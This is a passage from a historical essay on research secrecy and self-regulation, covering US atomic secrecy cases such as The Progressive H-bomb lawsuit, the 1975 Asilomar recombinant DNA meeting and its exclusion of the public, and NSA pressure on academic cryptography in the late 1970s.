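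Officials also discouraged research into whether the tests had harmed people. In 1965 Edward Weiss, a researcher at the US Public Health Service, found more leukaemia deaths than expected in two Utah counties downwind of the tests. The numbers were small enough that the excess could have been due to chance, which was a reason to do a larger study. A senior official of the commission warned colleagues that such studies could bring adverse public reaction, lawsuits and trouble for the Nevada test programme. Weiss's paper remained unpublished until reporters obtained it in the late 1970s.

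The commission also collected human tissue in the 1950s to measure how much fallout people had absorbed. Its staff used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants. The Advisory Committee found clear records showing that public relations was one reason for the secrecy, but it had trouble finding any security reason. In 1995, surviving participants could not easily reconstruct a security reason either.

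Government agencies also released radiation into the environment on purpose, usually to test weapons or equipment or to study how radiation spread. Congressional auditors knew of 13 such releases in late 1993, but later searches found several hundred. Where researchers have reconstructed the doses, they think the releases are unlikely to have directly harmed members of the public. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the Advisory Committee's judgement that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public.

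### The burning of Scientific American

In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, and *Scientific American* planned four articles on the decision. In the first, the physicist Louis Ridenour attacked the "bankruptcy of our secrecy policy", according to Bunk's *How an Article about the H-Bomb Landed Scientific American in the Middle*. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote the second, which urged the country to reconsider the bomb.

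Bethe had sent his draft to colleagues, and the commission learned of it. The commission demanded cuts after printing had begun. The magazine stopped the presses, and the government had 3,000 copies burned and the metal type melted down. Scientific American later recalled that the censorship made the front page of the *New York Times* on 1 April.

Gerard Piel, the editor, said that the deleted statements included information already in print, according to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950). His editors had not thought any of it secret, according to *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) in New Zealand's The Press. The commission had also ordered its scientists not to discuss even unclassified technical aspects of the bomb, because readers might take their remarks as official. After protests, it withdrew the wording but apparently kept the order.

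There was some logic to this. A foreign scientist would learn little from a journalist's guess, but the same guess from Bethe might show him which of many published ideas to pursue. The burning, however, gave a similar hint.

The evidence that the commission was protecting itself is weaker here than for the 1947 memo. The commission left Bethe's moral and political argument alone, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also published his article, *The Hydrogen Bomb*, that April. Bethe (1950) aimed to correct technical misconceptions as well as to discuss the morality of the weapon. But the commission's order to its staff kept many of the best-informed people out of the technical debate about its own programme.

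### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wanted to show that the secrecy around the hydrogen bomb was futile. Without access to classified documents, he wrote an account of how the bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. In February 1979 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's weapons work, received a copy to check for accuracy. It replied that parts were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors decided to print the full article, and the government sued.

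American courts rarely allow prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. One justice wrote that the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and others stressed that Congress had passed no law authorising a ban. This time the government had such a law, the Atomic Energy Act, which let courts block a disclosure in advance.

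James Goodale, a lawyer who had represented the *New York Times* in the 1971 case, explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government's theory was so broad that it required no proof that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The information only had to fit the definition of restricted data, and the publisher had to have the knowledge or intent that the act described. The government added that it could restrict even facts from public sources if a writer had combined them into something dangerous. *The Progressive* answered that the article would not cause the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that could justify a ban.

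Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. Warren (1979), in *United States of America v. The Progressive, Inc*, accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But he could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He saw no reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also weighed the risk of wrongly banning publication against that of wrongly allowing it, which he feared "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*.

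Even a small chance of one mistake may justify restraint when it could be so much worse than the other. But the argument depends on how small the chance is, and the department controlled much of the evidence about that. It kept many of the experts' statements secret, yet released two that supported its case. In one, the Secretary of Defense confirmed that Morland had described the basic principles correctly. Government weapons experts normally had to refuse to confirm or deny such articles, so the lawsuit gave foreign readers confirmation that the article alone could not.

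Four scientists at Argonne complained about this release in a letter to a senator in April 1979. The department then classified their letter and declassified it only in March 1980, the day before a House hearing on the case. By then, national publications had printed the letter in full. Manhattan Project scientists had warned of this danger in 1945.

Other people soon found similar information. In May 1979 Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in force. In August Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, sent newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing substantially the same restricted data as Morland's article. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley,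 but the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September.

The government dropped both cases the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The defendants had spent about $250,000 on lawyers. In a September 1980 settlement, the government agreed to release about 95% of the secret court papers, and the judge said it would not prosecute anyone.

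The case collapsed before an appeals court ruled, so the law on privately produced secrets remained as uncertain as before. The department told the House Committee that the act had worked, since two courts had enforced it, even though it had not prevented publication. Representative Paul McCloskey suggested to one of the department's lawyers that the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself. The lawyer said that this "may very well be true" but denied that it was a deliberate policy. An untested threat suited the department because a court that examined the doctrine closely might have struck it down.

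Nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a country that used it would have little reason to say so.

### Secrecy and the spread of the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The Department of Energy argued in 1980 that automatic secrecy was vital to stopping their spread, and some of the information kept secret was clearly valuable.

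Centrifuges are the best example. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff worried that centrifuges would let a country enrich uranium in small plants that were easy to hide. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a plant in the Netherlands. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Detailed engineering data saved these countries years of work, so withholding it from others probably delayed them by years. But Khan, like the wartime spies, was an insider, and no ban on publication could have stopped him.

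The record on hydrogen bombs also partly supports Warren's argument. France took more than eight years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test in 1968, partly because its scientists struggled to find the right concept. But China took less than three years, so a capable country could find the concept quickly on its own.

Secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb achieved less. Starting in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no knowledge of secret weapons work to design one from public sources. Within about three years they produced a design that experts judged workable. But they had no bomb material, and producing that material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Libya received weapon plans as well as centrifuge parts from Khan's network, but gave up its programme in 2003 before it had enriched enough uranium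 for a bomb.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspecting nuclear material rather than controlling information. West Germany, Japan and Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, but treaty commitments and domestic opposition gave them reasons not to, as did American protection for West Germany and Japan. These causes are hard to separate, but secrecy probably delayed some programmes by years, while government decisions and controls on material are the main reasons so few countries have the bomb.

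The 1956 panel's proposal would have preserved most of this benefit by keeping automatic secrecy for weapon design, though the government would have needed another rule to keep centrifuge technology secret. Publishing the truth about the plutonium patients or the radiation doses in Utah would not have helped any country build a bomb.

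## The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA and the public it left out

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments in their own field. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, they published their reasons and accepted the same limits themselves. Seven months later about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast and agreed on how the work could resume. Many critics objected more to who had made the rules than to the rules themselves.

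### Joining DNA from different species

Genes are stretches of DNA that carry instructions for making proteins. Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from pieces of different organisms. By 1973, making it had become fairly easy. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Scientists can use EcoRI to insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and then put the plasmid into a living bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and may also make the gene's protein, so scientists hoped bacteria could one day produce human insulin.

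Most laboratories used a strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he gave up the experiment after consulting colleagues.

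*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what Berg's group lost as a result. Mertz might have become the first person to clone a gene (copy it inside bacteria), but she chose not to try. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, did so with bacterial DNA. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped them clone frog DNA without telling Berg.

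When Boyer described the method at a conference in June 1973, someone remarked that "now we can put together any DNAs we want to" (Peterson, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, 2010). The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences for an expert panel, and the academy turned to Berg. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) recounts that researchers were telephoning Berg for materials for "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the danger. Many laboratories would soon be able to make a dangerous organism, so the field was open to the unilateralist's curse, in which one group can go ahead even if the others think it unwise.

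### The moratorium of 1974

On 26 July 1974, Berg's panel published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The panel also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

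Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Funders and suppliers helped. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments, and one company that sold the enzymes enclosed a notice forbidding customers to use them for the deferred work. Leo Szilard had no such help when he appealed for silence on fission in 1939.

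Delay also had drawbacks. At a smaller meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg answered the general point at the same meeting, saying that doing too little about the hazards would be "Russian roulette" with the health of scientists and of the people who depended on their judgement.

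### Who came to Asilomar

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance to allow frank discussion, and chose people who worked with recombinant DNA, planned to, or knew about its hazards. They included researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric, because large-scale production might bring the greatest hazards. Four lawyers and, by most counts, 16 journalists also attended, though the organisers counted 21 journalists. The organisers recorded the sessions but promised to use the tapes only for the archive.

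The best-known critics of the research belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. In an open letter to the meeting, they accused the "molecular biology community" of usurping the decision and demanded that the public take a direct part. Dworkin (1978), one of the four lawyers, says in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that these critics boycotted the meeting.

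The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who could not come, and then turned down the younger researcher he suggested in his place. Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a discussion of eugenics and of who controls research, and was not invited. Jonathan King, also of MIT, said that nobody had invited him, though Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore believed that someone had. Even if all of them had come, the meeting would have included nobody from the wider public.

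### An agenda limited to safety

Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering, because its ethical and political complications might obscure the technical discussion of hazards. He also ruled out military use, which the organisers regarded as settled by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Nobody formally banned talk of commerce, but it was not on the programme. Dworkin recalled that the chairs ignored questions about public policy or ruled them out of order, and told people to wait for the session on law and ethics on the third evening.

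This made practical sense because those attending could say something useful about how a bacterium might escape, and they had less than four days to reach an agreement. When many of the leading participants met again 25 years later, they agreed that the conference had succeeded only because it had kept to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

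They also had a more self-interested reason. Dworkin wrote that the only point of policy speakers raised freely was that scientists must avoid outside control. The historian Matthew Cobb likewise concludes that the scientists accepted rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones (Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

On the third evening, the lawyer Alexander Capron told the scientists, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments." He said that decision belonged to society. Dworkin then explained that an injured person might sue them. Any lawyer would have thought this obvious, but it shocked the audience. The next day, several people who had drafted the final statement told Dworkin that the legal session had strongly influenced it.

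The organisers had worked through most of the night on a text of about 2,500 words. Participants received it at 8.30 in the morning, began debating it at nine and had to finish by noon. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were "railroading" the group, but nearly everyone voted in favour.

### Four levels of containment

Berg later recalled that the debate changed course when someone suggested ranking experiments by risk and setting precautions for each rank. People who disagreed about whether the research was dangerous could then negotiate over particular cases. The table summarises the four levels in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

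| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make an organism more harmful, such as most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
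| Moderate | DNA from most animal viruses and from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The British biologist Sydney Brenner, another of the organisers, proposed the weakened bacteria. If a strain could not survive outside the laboratory, safety would depend less on the care of each worker. The participants agreed to defer some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. They described the levels as provisional and said that caution was needed because they did not know the risks.

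The NIH adopted interim rules at once and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Roy Curtiss, who worked with recombinant DNA, had suggested that the agency consult people outside science, because researchers might seem to have a vested interest. The published rules still broadly followed the scientific experts' advice. They applied to federally funded laboratories but not to private companies.

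### The patent that few participants knew about

In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of gene cloning, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the moratorium letter four months earlier. The timing was less suspect than it looks, because the legal deadline for applying was about to expire. Niels Reimers, who managed licences at Stanford, had proposed the patent after reading about the frog experiment in a newspaper, and Cohen had hesitated before agreeing.

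Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer in January 1975 to ask how they could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for, and wrote to Berg the same day. In February Reimers and Stanford's biochemists discussed how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application or giving it to an outside body, but the application went ahead. Berg, who feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety, did not tell the meeting about it. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning experiment, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

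The evidence does not suggest that anyone called the moratorium or the meeting to make money. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and his own restraint had already kept his group from doing the first cloning experiment. Cohen voted against the final statement, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for a research institute concerned with risks from AI. But Berg did not tell the participants about the patent, which was relevant to how outsiders would judge their work. If the patent had become known, Cobb writes, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

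Cohen told Stanford's patent attorney that he would not gain personally. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the two inventors, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarises an article by Cobb. Stanford later argued that it could use licences to make companies follow the NIH rules, which did not otherwise bind them. The idea was useful in principle, but Yi finds little evidence that licensing controlled how anyone used the technology.

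### The case against the closed meeting

Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, held his first hearings on recombinant DNA two months after Asilomar, Time's *Doomsday* reported. In a speech that spring he called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. He said they were making public policy in private, because they alone had decided to impose and then lift the moratorium, although the issues went far beyond their technical competence.

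The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later developed this objection in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), arguing that treating the dispute as a technical problem left the decision with technical experts. Molecular biologists appear to be the natural judges of how to keep a bacterium inside a laboratory, but on whether to do the research at all, or who should profit from it, they are citizens with an unusually large stake in the answer. Dworkin noticed that nobody at the meeting raised the possibility of not doing the research.

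The historian Charles Weiner said the meeting had dealt with "the means, not the ends" (quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, 2025). In Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, Susan Wright, who wrote *Molecular Politics* (1994), says the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. The moratorium letter had already asked the NIH for guidelines, which supports part of her account, but it does not show that the organisers narrowed the agenda to support that decision.

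Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study science and democracy, argue with Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that Asilomar set a worrying example by letting scientists decide which questions deserved public debate and when. In their view, the public could then only react to a technology that scientists had already developed and defined.

The scientists' expertise was incomplete even on safety. Most of the first recombinant DNA researchers had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and knew little about handling infectious microbes. The conference statement noted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, which was among the most important unknowns. More specialists in infection would have improved the discussion without widening the agenda.

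Dworkin thought it unfair to call the organisers immoral. They had stopped their own work, alerted the public and invited the press, and he doubted that any of them had benefited. But he concluded that scientists should not govern science, because even honest ones cannot rebut the charge that they are foxes guarding a chicken coop.

### Cambridge holds a public inquiry

The wider public entered the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. A local newspaper warned that microbes might escape. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a hearing and wrote that scientists might make something that "turns around to destroy the creator", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

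The city council met on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. The hall overflowed, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning. Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar, and scientists from Harvard and MIT tried to explain the method, but the councillors found it hard to follow. Two weeks later the council asked for a three-month pause and set up a citizens' review board.

The board's members included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and Krimsky, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. They visited laboratories at both universities and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. They also staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research.

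Early in 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards such as a city biohazards committee and tests for whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers. The council made the rules law, and unlike the NIH's rules, they bound private companies as well as universities.

The public inquiry was useful even though the board came close to the scientists' own conclusion, because it gave residents a reason to trust the rules without relying on the researchers' word. It also undermines the claim that only experts could have handled the question. The city had asked the board only about dangers to public health, so the board, like Asilomar, set aside the larger ethical issues. The organisers of Asilomar could therefore have kept their narrow agenda and still let outsiders judge their conclusions.

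### Scientists against federal legislation

By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission of 11 people, mostly nonscientists, to license laboratories. The commission could have sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

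Berg, who had asked for guidelines, now campaigned against turning them into law. He told Congress that controls on scientific inquiry would "stultify the creativity and initiative" behind the discovery and discourage young researchers. Cohen also fought the legislation, and in New York the biologist Norton Zinder lobbied until Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive state bill in the summer of 1977.

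The scientists had a reasonable argument for flexible rules. An agency can loosen a guideline when evidence improves, whereas a law may last for decades, as the definition of restricted data had. But voluntary or partly voluntary rules left gaps. Early in 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His team discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones for weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

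In September 1977 Cohen circulated new results showing that *E. coli* could join pieces of foreign DNA inside its own cells. Opponents of the bill took this as evidence that recombinant DNA already occurred in nature, though critics replied that Cohen had treated the bacteria to make them take up the DNA. Kennedy put off his bill that month. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, the legislation died in a House committee, partly because the chairman disliked the head of the subcommittee drafting it. Lobbying was therefore an important cause of the legislation's failure, but not the only one.

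By then a good deal of money was at stake. Boyer had founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, and Cohen advised Cetus, another young biotechnology company. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), published in the magazine of Science for the People, noted that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. But many of the scientists who opposed the bills had no company to protect, and academic researchers had reason enough to dislike inspectors and daily fines.

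The safety rules also affected which companies and laboratories succeeded. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, a method the NIH guidelines did not cover, and announced in September 1978 that bacteria had used the gene to make human insulin. Yi suggests that someone else might have won this race without Asilomar. Nobody seems to have planned this advantage, since Genentech did not exist when the scientists met.

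### What the missing disaster proves

The feared epidemics never came. Grace found that the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and that by 2015 the rules placed few limits on recombinant DNA research. The lack of accidents could mean that the precautions worked, but later experiments suggest that they were unnecessary for most of the work. In 1979, for example, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less infectious in mice than the virus itself.

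This supports James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, more than it supports the organisers. He had signed the moratorium letter, soon regretted it and argued at Asilomar for lifting the ban with or without rules. But nobody could have known in 1975 that he was right, and he complained that the scientists could not measure the risks. A temporary pause was a reasonable response to the danger of organisms that might multiply once they escaped.

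Grace concludes that most of the measures from the pause and the meeting were useful only if the risk was real, with better laboratory hygiene as the main exception. Hygiene did need attention, since every member of Berg's staff had antibodies to SV40 when he tested them after the 1973 meeting, which meant they had been exposed to the virus.

None of this vindicates the closed process. The organisms were less dangerous than people feared, and they would have been just as harmless if a public panel had overseen the work. The harmless outcome is also no evidence about the subjects that the organisers left out, such as weapons, which they were wrong to treat as settled. The Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A debate on weapons would probably not have exposed them, though, and Baltimore has since said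 that natural microbes still make more promising weapons than engineered ones.

Historians have also used the fiftieth anniversary to reconsider whether public involvement was a burden. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry. As MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains, a bank that lends money for a factory wants to know that the city will still allow it in ten years. The Cambridge law gave companies that assurance, and nearby towns copied it. The industry's association and property developers were soon asking for such rules. When Cambridge accidentally left its rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen officials reminded the city to restore them.

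Regulation helped the industry grow there, but so did the universities, which supplied ideas and staff. Regulation also drove some work away at first. The biologist Thomas Maniatis left Harvard for a time to work in a more secure laboratory in New York State, and Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva. Still, Scheffler's findings count against the scientists' prediction that local politics would cripple the field. They also show that a public process can end up serving companies, in this case without hiding anything from residents.

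A wider agenda has drawbacks too. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities, met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. Cobb, who took part, reports that they could not agree on a single statement, or even on one for each theme. Instead they published 27 appeals, each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. The organisers of 1975 were probably right that a narrower question was easier to settle, but they could still have told the participants about the patent.

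## Government pressure on open cryptography research

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to slow the publication of university research on cryptography, the science of codes. The agency breaks other countries' codes and makes those of the United States, and it had never had serious competition from American universities. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had limited their own work, the NSA wanted other people to limit theirs. It also could not fully explain the danger without revealing what it hoped to protect.

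### Codes for people who have never met

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, which governments often sent by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. In a small example, both sides openly choose the numbers 17 and 3. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other does the same with 7 and sends 11. Each then raises the number received to their own secret power and divides by 17, and both get a remainder of 8, which is the key. An eavesdropper sees every number sent but not 6, 7 or 8, and nobody knew a practical way to work out the secret numbers when the numbers used were hundreds of digits long. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, in which anyone can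 encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. These methods let a bank and a customer who had never met communicate in private.

According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break or notice weaknesses in the ones they had, and that researchers might publish principles that American code machines relied on. Some of those machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030, so a single paper could make a lot of equipment obsolete.

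The NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. But according to an internal history that the agency declassified in 2009, it regarded their technique as classified, and now it "was out in the open." The computer scientist Henry Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes this history in an article based partly on interviews with Hellman and with Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977.

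### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under the laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

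Hellman had already asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also advised against letting the graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, since a long court case would hurt them more than it would a tenured professor. In October the two students stood silently on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

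In 1978, the Senate intelligence committee found that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. Regardless of whose idea it was, the letter frightened people because the law was vague. The committee found no government harassment of researchers, but it concluded that the vagueness of the rules was bad for creative work.

### Two secrecy orders

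The next pressure was an official secrecy order against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented a device for encrypting computer data. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. Under a 1951 law, the patent office must keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that disclosure would harm national security, and in April 1978 the NSA had the office issue the order. Davida faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he discussed the device with anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

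Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several students in the room listened. He was supposed to report everyone who had received his work, but his department sent copies to anyone who asked, and he worried about having to prove he had not leaked it. After protests and newspaper coverage, the government lifted the order in June. Inman called it a mistake by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in print. He also said that nobody would have issued an order if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. That made the secrecy look arbitrary, since a foreign government could have used the idea just as easily if it had appeared in a journal.

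At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and two colleagues in Seattle. Inman personally approved this order. His reviewers had disagreed, and he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in doubtful cases. Nicolai said the agency had been bugging Americans' telephones for years and was trying to limit their privacy for that reason. The government lifted the order in October 1978. Inman later remarked that the dispute had helped market the scrambler, since customers could assume that a device the NSA wanted to suppress must work.

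The NSA did reform its procedure by requiring a board of senior staff to agree to each request. It withdrew 62 old orders in a single year, and by 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### The Justice Department's opinion

The rules Meyer had cited treated cryptographic equipment as a weapon of war, and they also covered technical information about weapons. A researcher who explained a cipher to a foreigner, even in an American lecture hall, could therefore be exporting arms without a licence.

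In May 1978 John Harmon, an assistant attorney general, sent the president's science adviser an opinion on these rules. He concluded that they were "unconstitutional insofar as they establish a prior restraint" on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. He said a narrower system of prepublication review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards.

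The Justice Department did not publish the opinion, and researchers kept working under rules that the department's lawyers thought invalid. A House subcommittee released the opinion in February 1980. Inman testified the next month that lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it, and joked that officials hire lawyers for "opinions that will support the positions you have taken".

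That February, the State Department tried to reassure researchers with a notice saying that basic theory needed no licence and that authors could publish in the United States without approval. But the notice also covered algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", and speakers still needed approval to disclose controlled data to foreigners at a conference. An author could therefore publish a method in print that was sold abroad, but might break the law by explaining the same method to a foreign visitor.

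### Inman's warning and the fight over grants

Inman broke with the NSA's tradition of silence. In a January 1979 speech, he said he had not lightly concluded that "unrestricted nongovernmental cryptologic activity poses a threat to the national security". He argued that if scholars published code-breaking research, foreign governments would fix the ciphers that the agency was reading.

Inman coupled his warning with limits on government restrictions that were stricter than those in the atomic energy law. He said any restriction should cover only a small core of critical information, and the government should have to justify it in court and compensate people who lost money. He did want legal authority similar to the rules on restricted data, but the NSA's history describes his proposed bill as "dead on arrival". President Carter's officials wanted less Pentagon control over research, and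 Congress wanted fewer limits on trade.

The NSA also tried to influence which research received money. In 1975 a researcher with ties to the agency told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, that only the NSA could legally pay for work on cryptography. Lawyers at both agencies found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. Fred Weingarten, the NSF official they met, agreed to send them proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret objections. In a memo soon afterwards, he wrote that the NSA was worried about its secrets but also seemed to want to "maintain their control and corner a bureaucratic expertise". This was one official's impression, recorded at the time, and his own agency had a stake in the dispute.

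In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security, and it offered to discuss supporting the work itself. Inman gave *Science* a milder explanation, saying that the two proposals had looked like good ones for starting the agency's own grant programme. An NSF official phoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". Inman called the next day to offer NSA money. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected.

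The foundation eventually paid for both projects. Adleman's grant, approved in December 1980, required him to tell the foundation about any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days during a review. MIT objected to similar wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different text before he received the grant in September 1981.

Research is hard to judge in advance. For example, the NSA had earlier reviewed and approved the grant proposal whose money Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

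### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman's call for discussion, along with the Davida affair, led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. It first met in March 1980. The nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and Daniel Schwartz, the NSA's general counsel. Davida represented the IEEE Computer Society.

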